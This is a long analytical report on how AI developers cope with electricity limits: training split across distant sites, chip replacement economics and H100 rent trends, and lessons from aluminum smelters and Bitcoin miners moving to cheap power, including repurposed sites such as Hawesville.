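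The design depends heavily on batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens per batch from research on smaller models, and the largest batch for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was 63 million tokens. With batches that small, each step would last 270 milliseconds, and adding a 220-millisecond exchange to each step would make the run about 80% longer. Such small batches would also be a problem on a single campus, because each of its 3.7 million GPUs would do very little work per step.

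The power supply is also less certain than the network. Epoch AI doubts that these plants could spare so much capacity. Some of them run mainly when demand peaks, which is when the grid most needs their output. The data centers would have to use less power at those times, as in the demand response schemes that the Duke researchers studied.

Splitting a run doesn't necessarily shorten the wait for a grid connection either. Epoch AI reports that requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, and every site in its design is larger than 200 MW. Getting each site below that size would take more than 50 sites. The developer would save time only if it could use the gas plants' existing connections or find places that approve medium-sized sites faster.

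Smaller sites have other advantages. Even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW campus might need more than one. Utilities also worry about building expensive equipment for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. They would have a better chance of replacing a 300 MW customer that left.

Epoch AI nevertheless expected developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses before they spread training over many sites. A network has more points of failure, and the developer has to find workers and get permits in several states. A campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need much more communication. Epoch AI thought companies would turn to networks for runs above 10 GW, with sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts.

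Events since then mostly fit that prediction. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no plans for an AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. Developers now plan to generate more than 2 GW at each of the Stargate sites in New Mexico and Shackelford County. The more power developers can generate at a single campus, the longer they can put off splitting their training runs. But the permit delays at those sites show why a developer might not want to depend on one location.

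### What companies have tried

Nvidia ran one of the clearest tests of ordinary training over a long distance. It trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on about 3,000 GPUs, first in a single data center and then in two about 1,000 km apart. Nvidia reported that the split system ran at over 96% of the single-site speed. If the GPUs were H100s, they drew only about 4 MW, so a 10 GW run would use more than 2,000 times as much power. The test also involved only two sites, which are easier to coordinate than 23.

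Google has trained frontier models across multiple data centers, as its technical report for Gemini 1.5 describes. Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's leaders, later said the data centers were in more than one metropolitan area. Google hasn't made clear how far apart those areas were, but EPRI cites reports of Google clusters spread over 15 to 50 miles. Sites that close might still depend on the same utility or stretch of grid, so splitting a run between them may not get around a regional power shortage.

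Google has also tested Decoupled DiLoCo over much longer distances. It trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly what existing connections between data centers can provide. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement (Douillard, 2026), reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same kind of links. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because a company planning a large conventional run would install much faster links.

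Microsoft has built a network designed to let multiple sites support a single training job, as general manager Alistair Speirs describes in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. In November 2025 the company announced that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* TechInformed reported that the network had grown by 120,000 miles of fiber in a year and that OpenAI is one of its users.

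But the network has other uses. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that training now includes separate jobs, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and that the network lets the company move work to wherever chips are free. Microsoft could benefit from that even if it never split a large pretraining run between the two sites. The announcements are good evidence that Microsoft considers long links worth paying for, but weaker evidence of how well those links work for one huge run.

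Smaller groups have tried to train models over the ordinary internet, using computers that belong to many people. Epoch AI found that their largest pretraining runs used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier runs. Total computation in such projects has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts they can gather enough chips this decade. Governments that want to oversee AI by watching large data centers still have reason to follow their progress. Frontier developers are unlikely to copy these projects because purpose-built data centers are more efficient.

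### Whether reinforcement learning changes the answer

Reinforcement learning makes training more like inference, because much of the work is generating attempts at problems. The attempts don't depend on each other, so different sites can generate them, just as they can answer different users' questions.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the sites often use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they can keep working while they wait for the next one.

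The links can therefore be much slower. Suppose a central site sends out a new version of the 10-trillion-parameter model every ten minutes. Each version is 20 terabytes, so each site has to receive about 0.27 terabits per second, around 5,000 times less than the 1,300 terabits per second in the earlier example. The attempts are mostly text, and a billion tokens take up only a few gigabytes.

Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training, used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines helped generate attempts, and generating them took four times as much computing as the training itself. If a 10 GW run had the same ratio and power use were proportional to computing, 8 GW could be spread over many sites and only 2 GW would need fast connections. Those 2 GW would fit on the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin.

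The ratio could be very different for a frontier model. Prime Intellect deliberately shifted work toward generation by discarding groups of attempts the model could not learn from. Pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, also still requires frequent data exchanges. A company that wanted to use all 10 GW for pretraining would need either a huge campus or a fast network.

But most of an AI company's computing is already easy to spread out. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. Many experiments are separate, smaller runs that can be done at different sites. If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training, limits on the size of individual sites will affect less of the company's total computing.

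### The limits on inference

Inference is easier to move than training, but distance adds to the time users wait for answers. A signal takes about 40 milliseconds to travel 4,000 km through fiber and back. A chatbot often takes seconds to begin its answer, so few people would notice the added delay. Live conversation and other fast exchanges leave less room for delay, particularly if each task involves many round trips.

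Demand for inference varies more than demand for training. A company needs enough chips and power for the busiest hours, or it has to make some users wait. It can use spare capacity at quieter times to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. It can also send requests to another region when the local grid is under strain, if it has idle chips there.

Spreading training across sites does not reduce the total electricity that AI needs. Twenty-three sites that together draw 10 GW use as much power as one 10 GW campus, and they still need transformers, substations and people to install them. If inference demand grows faster than the total power supply, developers will have to choose between serving users and training new models, even if they can train across any distance.

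## How far more efficient chips can replace new power

Unlike splitting training between sites, using more efficient chips can reduce AI's total need for electricity. Under CSIS's "Watt's Law," AI output depends on the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, measured in tokens per joule. A developer that can't get another gigawatt could therefore increase its output by replacing the old chips in a building that already has power. If American data centers replaced all the AI chips they had at the end of 2025, the gain might equal about 13 GW of new data centers. That is less than the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2026, and demand for computing is growing much faster than chips are improving.

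### When to replace a working chip

At a site with power to spare, the owner should keep an old chip for as long as it earns more than it costs to run, which can be years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, estimates that an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, costs about $0.40 an hour to run, of which only $0.05 is electricity. Six years after its launch, an A100 still rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour.

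A power limit changes the decision, because the old chip then takes up watts that a better chip could use. Replacing it pays if:

**value per unit of output × (new output per watt − old output per watt) > yearly cost per watt of new chips**

The price of electricity doesn't affect the comparison, because the site draws the same power before and after the chips are replaced. The price of the old chips doesn't affect it either, because the owner has already paid it.

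Suppose the old chips earn $10 a year for each watt they draw. New ones produce three times as much per watt and cost $35 per watt.

- Over five years, the new chips cost $7 per watt a year.
- They earn $30 a year, or $20 more than the old ones, so the owner should replace the old chips.
- If the price of AI output falls by two-thirds, the old chips earn $3.33 and the new ones $10. The gain is then about $6.70, which is less than $7, so the owner should keep the old chips.

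On the same numbers, one more watt filled with new chips would earn $30 a year at the original price and need $7 a year of hardware, so the shadow price of power would be $23 per watt per year before electricity. Keeping an old chip that earns $10 a year on that watt therefore costs its owner $13 a year in missed income, even though the chip looks profitable.

At $10 per watt, new chips have to produce at least 1.7 times as much per watt as old chips to be worth buying. If output per watt rises 40% a year, that takes about 19 months. After the fall in the price of AI output, new chips would need to produce 3.1 times as much, which takes more than three years. Cheaper AI output therefore keeps old chips in use longer when power is short. At a site with spare power, it leads to earlier retirement because it brings the old chips' income closer to their running cost.

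If new chips are scarce too, they should fill empty halls that already have power before they replace old chips elsewhere. A watt's worth of new chips adds $30 a year in an empty hall, but only $20 where it replaces old chips. Based on five years of those gains, the owner of an empty hall could pay up to $150 for chips that normally cost $35, while the owner of a full one could pay up to $100.

So far companies have behaved this way. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said most installed chips stay where they are and most new ones go into new buildings, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amkor, Arista @ UBS Tech Conference*. If powered sites become scarcer than chips in 2027, that should start to change.

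### What newer chips get from a watt

The 40% annual improvement applies only to the chips, which get about 40% of a site's power. Epoch AI derived that share for Nvidia's GB200 systems by multiplying three overhead factors: 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for network switches and other equipment outside the servers, and 1.4 for cooling and losses. Each watt of GPU power thus requires 2.44 watts at the site. Halving the power GPUs need for a job would cut the site's power use by less than 30% if the other IT equipment used as much as before.

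Better cooling also helps. Cutting the last factor from 1.4 to 1.1 would leave room for 27% more IT equipment, but a site can do that only once. AI companies started out in modern data centers, as Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026*, so they have already used the biggest efficiency gains of the past. Future gains will have to come mainly from better chips and models and from keeping the chips busy.

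Tests that run actual models show much bigger gains than 40% a year. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) analyzed CoreWeave's measurements of a pre-production Rubin system. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that replays the work of coding agents, and SemiAnalysis has a similar benchmark called AgentX. The H200 in these comparisons is an H100 with more memory, and the GB300 is a late version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

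| Old and new chip | Gain in output per watt | Job | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 to Rubin | About 2 times | Up to 100 tokens a second per user | Ibarra and colleagues |
| GB300 to Rubin | About 4 times | 200 tokens a second per user | Ibarra and colleagues |
| GB300 to Rubin | Up to 30 times | Coding agents at 160 tokens a second | Nvidia |
| H200 to GB300 | Up to 15 times | Coding agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nvidia |
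| H200 to GB300 | Up to 80 times | Coding agents using Kimi K3 | Nvidia |

The largest multiples come from jobs that the older system can barely do. Ibarra and colleagues note that Rubin's advantage reaches 5.4 times at 300 tokens a second because the GB300 is at its limit at that speed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and doesn't fit on a single B200 server, and Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that engineers haven't tuned its software for the Hopper generation. But with few users at a time, the H200 could run DeepSeek V4 Pro at a cost close to the B200's.

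Nvidia reported on its blog that the GB300 supported up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 in the Artificial Analysis benchmark. The comparison counts only the power used by the GPUs and their memory, and Nvidia tuned the GB300 system while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. Part of the gain also comes from using less precise numbers. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) found in *AI Value Capture* that a GB300 produced 17 times as many tokens as an H100 when both used 8-bit numbers, and 32 times as many when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips such as the H100 don't natively support.

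Developers can also get more output from the chips they already have. Three software improvements described in the same article raised the output of a single B300 chip 14-fold. A developer short of power would want those gains first, since they need no new hardware.

### What the swap is worth at actual rents

Rents suggest that replacement is much less profitable than the benchmarks imply. In mid-October 2026 the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour, according to a transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Dborin, in *What is a Megawatt Worth?*, puts the GB300's rent at around $6 an hour and the power for a rack of 72 at about 143 kW. If the chips are always rented out:

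- An H100 with its share of the server, network and cooling draws 1.3 to 1.4 kW, so it earns $17 to $19 per watt a year.
- A GB300 draws about 2 kW and earns about $26.
- The gain is therefore roughly $8 to $9 per watt a year.
- GB300 systems cost $37.40 per watt, by Nishball and colleagues' estimate. That is $7.50 a year over five years, or $9 at the 24% yearly rate that Epoch AI uses to include a return for investors.

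A company that rents out chips would therefore roughly break even, before paying to rebuild the hall. Dborin estimates that the tokens from a GB300 typically bring in 3 to 10 times its rent, so a company that sells the output of its own models could do much better and has more reason to replace old chips.

Morgan Stanley applies similar reasoning to purchases of new chips. According to 李, the bank thinks customers short of power are more likely to postpone buying custom AI chips, because these produce fewer tokens per gigawatt than Nvidia's GPUs. Shipments don't show such delays yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google's custom chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Google has good reason to buy whatever chips it can while every kind is scarce.

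### Why an old hall may not take new racks

BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, suggests putting Nvidia's newest chips into existing data centers until new sites open. Wallstreetcn, summarizing Bryant's column, adds that this would increase the big cloud companies' already enormous capital spending and their depreciation costs.

The building may also be unsuitable. Many older halls cool their servers with air, but Rubin systems need full liquid cooling, according to MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). The owner of an air-cooled hall would have to install pipes, pumps and equipment to carry the heat outside. A GB300 rack also draws as much power as about 110 H100s with their servers and network equipment. A hall designed for lighter loads may have enough total power but be unable to deliver that much to one rack.

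The hall earns nothing during this work. In the earlier example, it would forgo $5 per watt if it closed for six months. Spread over five years, that raises the yearly cost of the swap from $7 to $8 per watt, not counting the pipes and wiring.

Halls built for Blackwell systems should be much easier to convert, because they already have liquid cooling and Rubin uses the same basic rack design. But they would gain less, since Rubin produces only about twice as much per watt as the GB300 at ordinary speeds. Halls with the oldest chips would gain the most, but they need the most rebuilding.

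American data centers had about 20 GW of AI chips at the end of 2025. Even if every hall could be converted, replacing all of those chips with ones that produce three times as much per watt would add only as much output as about 13 GW of new data centers filled with the new chips. That would make up for less than half of the 32 GW shortfall that Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2028. If the new chips produced only twice as much per watt, the gain would be 10 GW.

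The swap would also cost nearly $600 billion at Rubin's price of $38.10 per watt of IT power, compared with about $530 billion for building 13 GW of new data centers. Developers would therefore replace old chips to avoid waiting for power rather than to save money.

### Whether an H100 is gaining or losing value

How soon owners replace their chips also affects their profits. A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over its expected life, which accountants call depreciation. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, argues that big technology companies overestimate how long their chips will last. They typically assume five or six years, while Burry, by Patel's account, thinks it is three years or less. In November 2025 Burry estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave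 proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

Patel claimed in March 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. Rents had actually fallen a long way since 2023, though they had begun to recover:

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Market rate |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot, meaning without a long contract |
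| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | Index from the trading platform Ornn |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transaction index |

Most of these figures come from Zeoli, and the September one comes from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The figures measure slightly different things, but the fall from 2023 and the recovery from late 2025 are too large for that to explain.

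Patel bases his claim on what the chip can produce. GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-4 and takes less computing to run, so an H100 can now produce more tokens, and each is worth more. The owner can charge for this only if renters have no better option. Patel calculates that if Nvidia could supply unlimited new chips, the rent for an H100 would fall from $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. But new chips are scarce, so AI companies have agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for two or three years, according to Patel.

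Patel's view is therefore strongest if chips stay scarce, and Burry's would gain strength if power became the tighter limit. A shortage of either raises the rent on a working H100, but in a power shortage its resale price can fall at the same time, because a newer chip can take its place in the data center.

An old hall that can't take new racks is an exception, because newer chips can't use its power. In August CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Tom's Hardware attributes the demand for old chips partly to power constraints and older buildings.

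The return on a chip also depends on when it was bought. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second. It paid for itself in about 17 months, so even a three-year life would have been profitable. On the same assumptions, an H100 rented out at the October 2025 low would earn about $8,000 a year and take five years to pay back $40,000.

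Evidence about wear is unlikely to settle the argument. At one American supercomputing center, staff replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year, and Google rented out its P100 chips until nine years after their launch. But Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips that still work don't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment pays.

The evidence so far favors chip lifetimes longer than three years, though rents have risen most for the newest chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the median advertised rent for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For chips from 2020 to 2023, it rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips on offer changed over that time, which may explain part of the difference.

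### Efficiency against growth

To keep AI's power use steady, output per watt would have to grow as fast as demand. If computing keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, then over the four years to the end of 2030:

- Computing grows 39-fold.
- Computing per watt grows 3.8-fold.
- Power therefore has to grow about 10-fold.

The chips sold by late 2026 need a little over 50 GW, so this would take AI past 500 GW, more than the average output of all American power plants in 2023. Growth in computing will probably have to slow before then. But if AI's power supply stopped growing, computing would grow only as fast as efficiency and would reach about a tenth of its trend level by 2030.

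Replacing chips more often would give a one-time boost. With power fixed and chips spread evenly across ages, replacing them every three years instead of every six would raise total computing by nearly 50%, after which it would again grow 40% a year. Owners would also have to buy twice as many chips each year.

Better models and software also reduce the power needed for a given amount of work. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much work. With a 1.4-fold gain in computing per watt, agent work per watt grows about 2.5-fold a year. If demand for that work grew more slowly than that, AI companies could meet it without more power.

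Demand for computing has been growing faster than chip efficiency. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Ostrovsky explains that efficiency adds to demand because developers use the savings to build larger and more capable models, which attract more customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Better hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.3, and the rest came from tripling its electric power each year.

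## What Bitcoin mining and aluminum smelting show about moving to cheap power

More efficient chips won't stop AI's electricity use from growing, so developers have to keep finding places with power. Aluminum smelters and Bitcoin miners have had the same problem for much longer, and both industries moved across the world for cheaper electricity. AI developers have much less reason to chase low prices and care more about how soon a site can get power. They are moving into old smelter and mining sites because those already have large grid connections.

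### Why aluminum takes so much electricity

Smelters make aluminum from alumina, a compound of aluminum and oxygen. They dissolve it in molten salt and separate the two elements with an electric current. Each atom of aluminum needs three electrons, so a tonne of metal takes about 3 million ampere-hours of charge, however good the smelter is. From there:

- At 4.2 volts, typical of a modern cell, that charge takes about 12.5 MWh.
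- Some of the metal turns back into alumina, which wastes about 5% of the current and raises the total to around 13 MWh.
- Older cells run at higher voltages, and the rest of the plant needs power too.

*Strategic Loads* (Seo, 2026) puts smelters' actual electricity use at 13 to 16 MWh per tonne of aluminum, and electricity's share of production costs at about 40%. At 15 MWh per tonne, an extra $10 per megawatt-hour adds $150 to the cost of a tonne. A smelter can't pass that on to customers, because aluminum sells at a world price. But the metal is easy to ship, so companies can build smelters far from the factories that use it.

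### The rise and fall of the Northwest smelters

The federal Bonneville Dam on the Columbia River started producing power in 1938. Congress soon complained about the dam's low revenue, and the dam's managers needed large customers. According to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, Alcoa signed the first smelter contract in 1939, for 32.5 MW. The Northwest eventually had ten smelters, with about 40% of US smelting capacity. At full operation they drew 3,150 MW on average, about 2.6 times as much as the largest AI data center of late 2026.

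The aluminum smelters' cheap power didn't last. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold it to them, raised its rates by nearly 250% between 1979 and 1983 as the costs of a nuclear building program grew. In 1996 and 1997 the smelters gave up some of their long-term contracts to buy cheaper power on the wholesale market. Then a power shortage on the West Coast in 2000 and 2001 raised wholesale prices 10- to 20-fold or more.

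Smelters that still had cheap contracts could now earn more by selling their electricity than by making aluminum with it. In December 2000 Kaiser Aluminum shut its Mead smelter near Spokane and sold power that had cost it $22.50 per megawatt-hour back to Bonneville for $555, according to Living Economics, which cites a newspaper report. Aluminum then sold for about $1,500 a tonne, so a megawatt-hour produced about $100 of metal, before subtracting the cost of alumina and labor. Norsk Hydro cut production at the Goldendale smelter by 75% and kept paying its workers (Oil & Gas Journal, *Northwest aluminum smelters curtail production to sell electricity instead of aluminum*, 2000). By June 2001 Bonneville was paying smelters $20 per megawatt-hour to stay shut (GlobeSt, *Smelter owner agrees to stay offline*, 2001).

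By that summer all ten smelters had closed or were barely running. Some reopened, but Alcoa stopped production at the last one, in Ferndale, Washington, in 2020.

An AI company's chips earn $1,100 to $1,400 per megawatt-hour in rent, so at $555 it would have kept running and joined the customers bidding for the smelters' electricity.

Smelting companies built new plants where power was cheap and let their old ones close instead of moving them. Norway and Quebec had hydropower, and Iceland built a 690 MW hydroelectric plant for an Alcoa smelter that opened in 2007. The Gulf states had natural gas, and Bahrain's smelter now draws 1.6 GW. China, which relies heavily on coal power, makes about 60% of the world's aluminum. The United States had about 30 smelters in 1980 and has five now.

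Moving abroad for cheap power can expose plants to war. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian forces bombed smelters in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to 凤凰AI研究院's *美国铝厂关闭后改挖比特币建数据中心，美铝3.15亿美元卖厂区* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting.

### Why Bitcoin miners follow the electricity price

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that make guesses until one meets a target set by the network. The winner adds a block of transactions to Bitcoin's shared ledger and collects new coins. The software adjusts the target about every two weeks so that miners find a block roughly every ten minutes. Adding machines therefore reduces what each machine earns without producing more coins. All miners get the same average reward per guess and can buy the same machines, so a miner's main advantage over its rivals is cheaper electricity.

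The most a miner can pay for power without losing money on each hour of operation is:

**break-even price per MWh = daily revenue per petahash per second ÷ (0.024 × joules per terahash)**

Butterfill's *Q1 2026 Bitcoin Mining Report* (2026) reported that miners' daily revenue had briefly fallen below $30 per petahash per second, a five-year low. A petahash is 1,000 terahashes, and a terahash is a trillion guesses. At $30, a machine that uses 20 joules per terahash breaks even when electricity costs about $62 per megawatt-hour, and an older one that uses 30 joules breaks even at $42. Butterfill estimated that 15–20% of older machines were losing money.

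Electricity also costs miners more than their machines do. If a machine costs $15 per terahash per second and lasts four years, power at $50 per megawatt-hour makes up about 70% of the combined cost.

Bitcoin miners in China used to move their machines with the seasons. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the rainy months, when its hydropower was cheapest, while the share of coal-dependent Xinjiang fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. These figures come from *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), which analyzes data collected by the University of Cambridge.

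### After China's ban

China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. The table gives Cambridge's estimates of each country's share of the world's mining computation. The August 2021 figures come from Blockworks' *China’s Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here’s Why* and the January 2022 figures from Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining electricity update* (2022).

| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
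|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | No figure | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

These shares are rough because Cambridge based its 2019 to 2021 estimates on groups of miners with only about 37% of the network's computing power. Some Chinese miners were probably hiding their location in August 2021, which would explain part of the jump from zero to 21%. China's share had also been falling well before the ban.

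Even so, the industry recovered quickly. Total computation hit a low of 57 exahashes per second (an exahash is a million terahashes) on June 27, 2021, but by December 21 it was back up to 194, almost its level before the ban. New machines and secret mining in China contributed, but miners had clearly moved a lot of equipment abroad in six months.

Kazakhstan offered cheap coal power next door to China, but its grid couldn't handle so many new customers. The country ran short of electricity that winter, and in late January 2022 the national grid operator cut off miners' power for about a week. By 2024 Kazakhstan accounted for only 2.6% of the power use that miners reported in another Cambridge survey, according to Blockchaining's *The United States Absorbed Most of the World's Bitcoin Mining*. That survey covered about half the network and measured something different, so it's uncertain how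 far Kazakhstan's share fell.

### How AI differs

The comparison below values aluminum at $3,000 a tonne and Bitcoin mining at the low of $30 a day. The AI column uses the costs and rents from earlier sections.

| | Aluminum | Bitcoin | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity's share of cost | About 40% | About 70% | About 7% |
| Value produced per MWh | $190 to $230 | $42 to $62 | $1,100 to $1,400 |
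| Cost of moving | A new smelter, which takes most of a decade to build | Shipping the machines and putting up simple buildings | Shipping the chips, plus about $14 billion per GW for buildings and power equipment |
| Tolerance of interruption | A few hours before the cells start to freeze, then months to restart | Can stop at any time | Can cut about a quarter of its power for several hours |
| Need for fast links | None | An ordinary internet connection | Modest for most inference, very high for training split between sites |
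| Sensitivity to theft | Low | Low, since the coins can be kept elsewhere | High, since a thief can copy the model weights |

Halving the price of electricity would cut an aluminum smelter's costs by about 20% and a Bitcoin miner's by 35%, but an AI data center's by only 3 or 4%. At a 1 GW site, paying $40 per megawatt-hour instead of $80 saves $0.35 billion a year, or $1.75 billion over five years. The five-year saving equals about two months' rent. A developer that already owns its chips is therefore better off with the expensive site if it opens three months sooner.

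For a developer that hasn't bought the chips yet, each year of delay costs only the surplus, perhaps $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion, so the same saving would make up for a delay of 6 to 14 months. A developer could therefore choose between two sites based on power prices if both would open at about the same time, but cheap power can't make up for waiting five to seven years for a new grid connection.

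Moving working chips to cheaper power makes even less sense. If the move took them offline for two months, the lost rental income would cancel out the savings from five years of half-price electricity. Builders also probably couldn't replace a country's AI data centers in six months.

### One grid connection, two industries

Century Aluminum's smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, stopped production in 2022 because electricity cost too much, and more than 600 people lost their jobs. The smelter kept its 482 MW grid connection, according to AlCircle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role*. In February 2026 the Bitcoin mining company TeraWulf bought the site for $200 million. Five months later Anthropic signed a 20-year lease worth about $19 billion for 401 MW of IT power.

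Seo's figures help explain why Anthropic wanted a site that Century had given up. A new smelter needs power at around $40 per megawatt-hour for decades, while data centers can operate at around $115. American industry paid an average of $81 in 2024, which is too much for a new smelter but not for a data center. Seo's employer, the energy policy group SAFE, wants Congress to subsidize smelters' power, so it has reason to stress the gap between the two prices. But developers already pay at least $115 for some on-site generation, which supports the data center figure.

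The lease also gives a rough idea of what early power is worth. Anthropic will pay an average of $2.4 million a year per megawatt. TeraWulf plans to invest $3 billion to $4 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), or $7.5 million to $10 million per megawatt. At the 13% yearly rate that Epoch AI uses for buildings and power equipment, that investment costs TeraWulf $1 million to $1.3 million a year per megawatt. The remaining $1.1 million to $1.4 million equals $120 to $160 per megawatt-hour, more than most American factories pay for electricity itself. Some of it must cover TeraWulf's running costs and the risk that Anthropic can't keep paying for 20 years, so the premium for getting power early is smaller, but it could still be large.

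Century received much less for the grid connection: $200 million, or about $0.4 million per megawatt, which equals about two weeks' rent on the chips the site could power. If large connections were almost impossible to find, Century should have been able to charge far more. TeraWulf may have bought early and cheaply, or buyers may have had other options, such as generating their own power.

TeraWulf expects to open the first part of the Hawesville campus in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. That is about two years after it bought the site, roughly as long as a large data center takes to build, so construction time probably affects the opening date more than the wait for electricity does.

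### From mining coins to housing AI

Bitcoin miners have strong reasons to switch to AI. They control grid connections, and AI chips earn about 20 times as much per megawatt-hour as a fairly efficient mining machine did at the recent low. Even after paying for the chips, an AI company can easily outbid a miner for the same power. TeraWulf's deals illustrate the terms of such a switch. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) and Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf expands data center partnership with Fluidstack* give details of the first two, which those law firms worked on.

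| Site | Tenant | Capacity | Contract | Average per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | Over 360 MW | $6.7 billion over 10 years | Up to $1.9 million |
| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack | 168 MW | $9.5 billion over 25 years | $2.3 million |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | Anthropic | 401 MW | $19 billion over 20 years | $2.4 million |

Fluidstack is an AI cloud company, and Google guaranteed $4.5 billion of its obligations under these contracts. The average rent at Hawesville is over a quarter higher than at Lake Mariner. Powered sites could have become scarcer, but long leases also often include annual increases. If the rent in both contracts rose 3% a year, Hawesville's longer term alone would explain more than half of the difference.

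Publicly traded Bitcoin miners have announced more than $114 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, according to *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases* (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026). They signed about $44 billion of that in the six weeks before the article appeared in August. Only about a quarter of the leased capacity was running.

CoinShares, a cryptocurrency fund manager, counts about 2 GW in operation at eight of the largest miners, more than 5 GW under construction and another 12 GW planned. If everything running or under construction went to AI, it would provide about 7 GW, roughly 9% of the 80 GW that American AI still had to add after 2025 to reach 100 GW. The planned sites could bring the total to 19 GW, but many may never open.

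AI companies mainly get a power connection from miners. Simple mining sheds are rarely suitable for liquid-cooled racks, and Anthropic's campus in Hawesville, for example, will be purpose-built. CoinShares points out that miners can stop whenever the grid is short of power, and grid operators pay them to do it, whereas AI data centers pay for constant supply. A connection that allowed for frequent interruptions may therefore need upgrades or on-site generators before it can serve AI.

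Old smelter sites could add a few more gigawatts. Alcoa wants to raise $500 million to $1 billion from ten of its American sites over five years, according to Aluminum Market Update. They include Wenatchee and Longview in Washington, where smelters once ran on Columbia River power. If every site could draw as much as Alcoa's Massena East site in New York, which has equipment for 435 MW, the ten would provide about 4.4 GW. The total is probably lower, since Massena East was one of the country's largest smelters. In Maryland, a developer bought another former Alcoa smelter, with 2,100 acres, for a data center campus, according to the Maryland Department of Commerce.

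### When the host changes its mind

Smelters and miners both lost power that their hosts had once willingly supplied. Bonneville reduced its deliveries to about 60% of the smelters' earlier contracts in the late 1990s and to 40% in 2001. Kazakhstan's grid operator cut off miners within a year of their arrival. AI developers face the same risk and would find it harder to leave because they can't take their buildings and power equipment with them. They are also signing 10- to 25-year leases, long enough for local politics to change several times.

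Host regions have little reason to favor customers that use a lot of power and employ few people. Bonneville's first administrator, J.D. Ross, opposed smelters for that reason in 1938, and opponents of data centers make the same complaint today. The ten Northwest smelters employed about 11,000 people at their peak, or 3.5 per megawatt.

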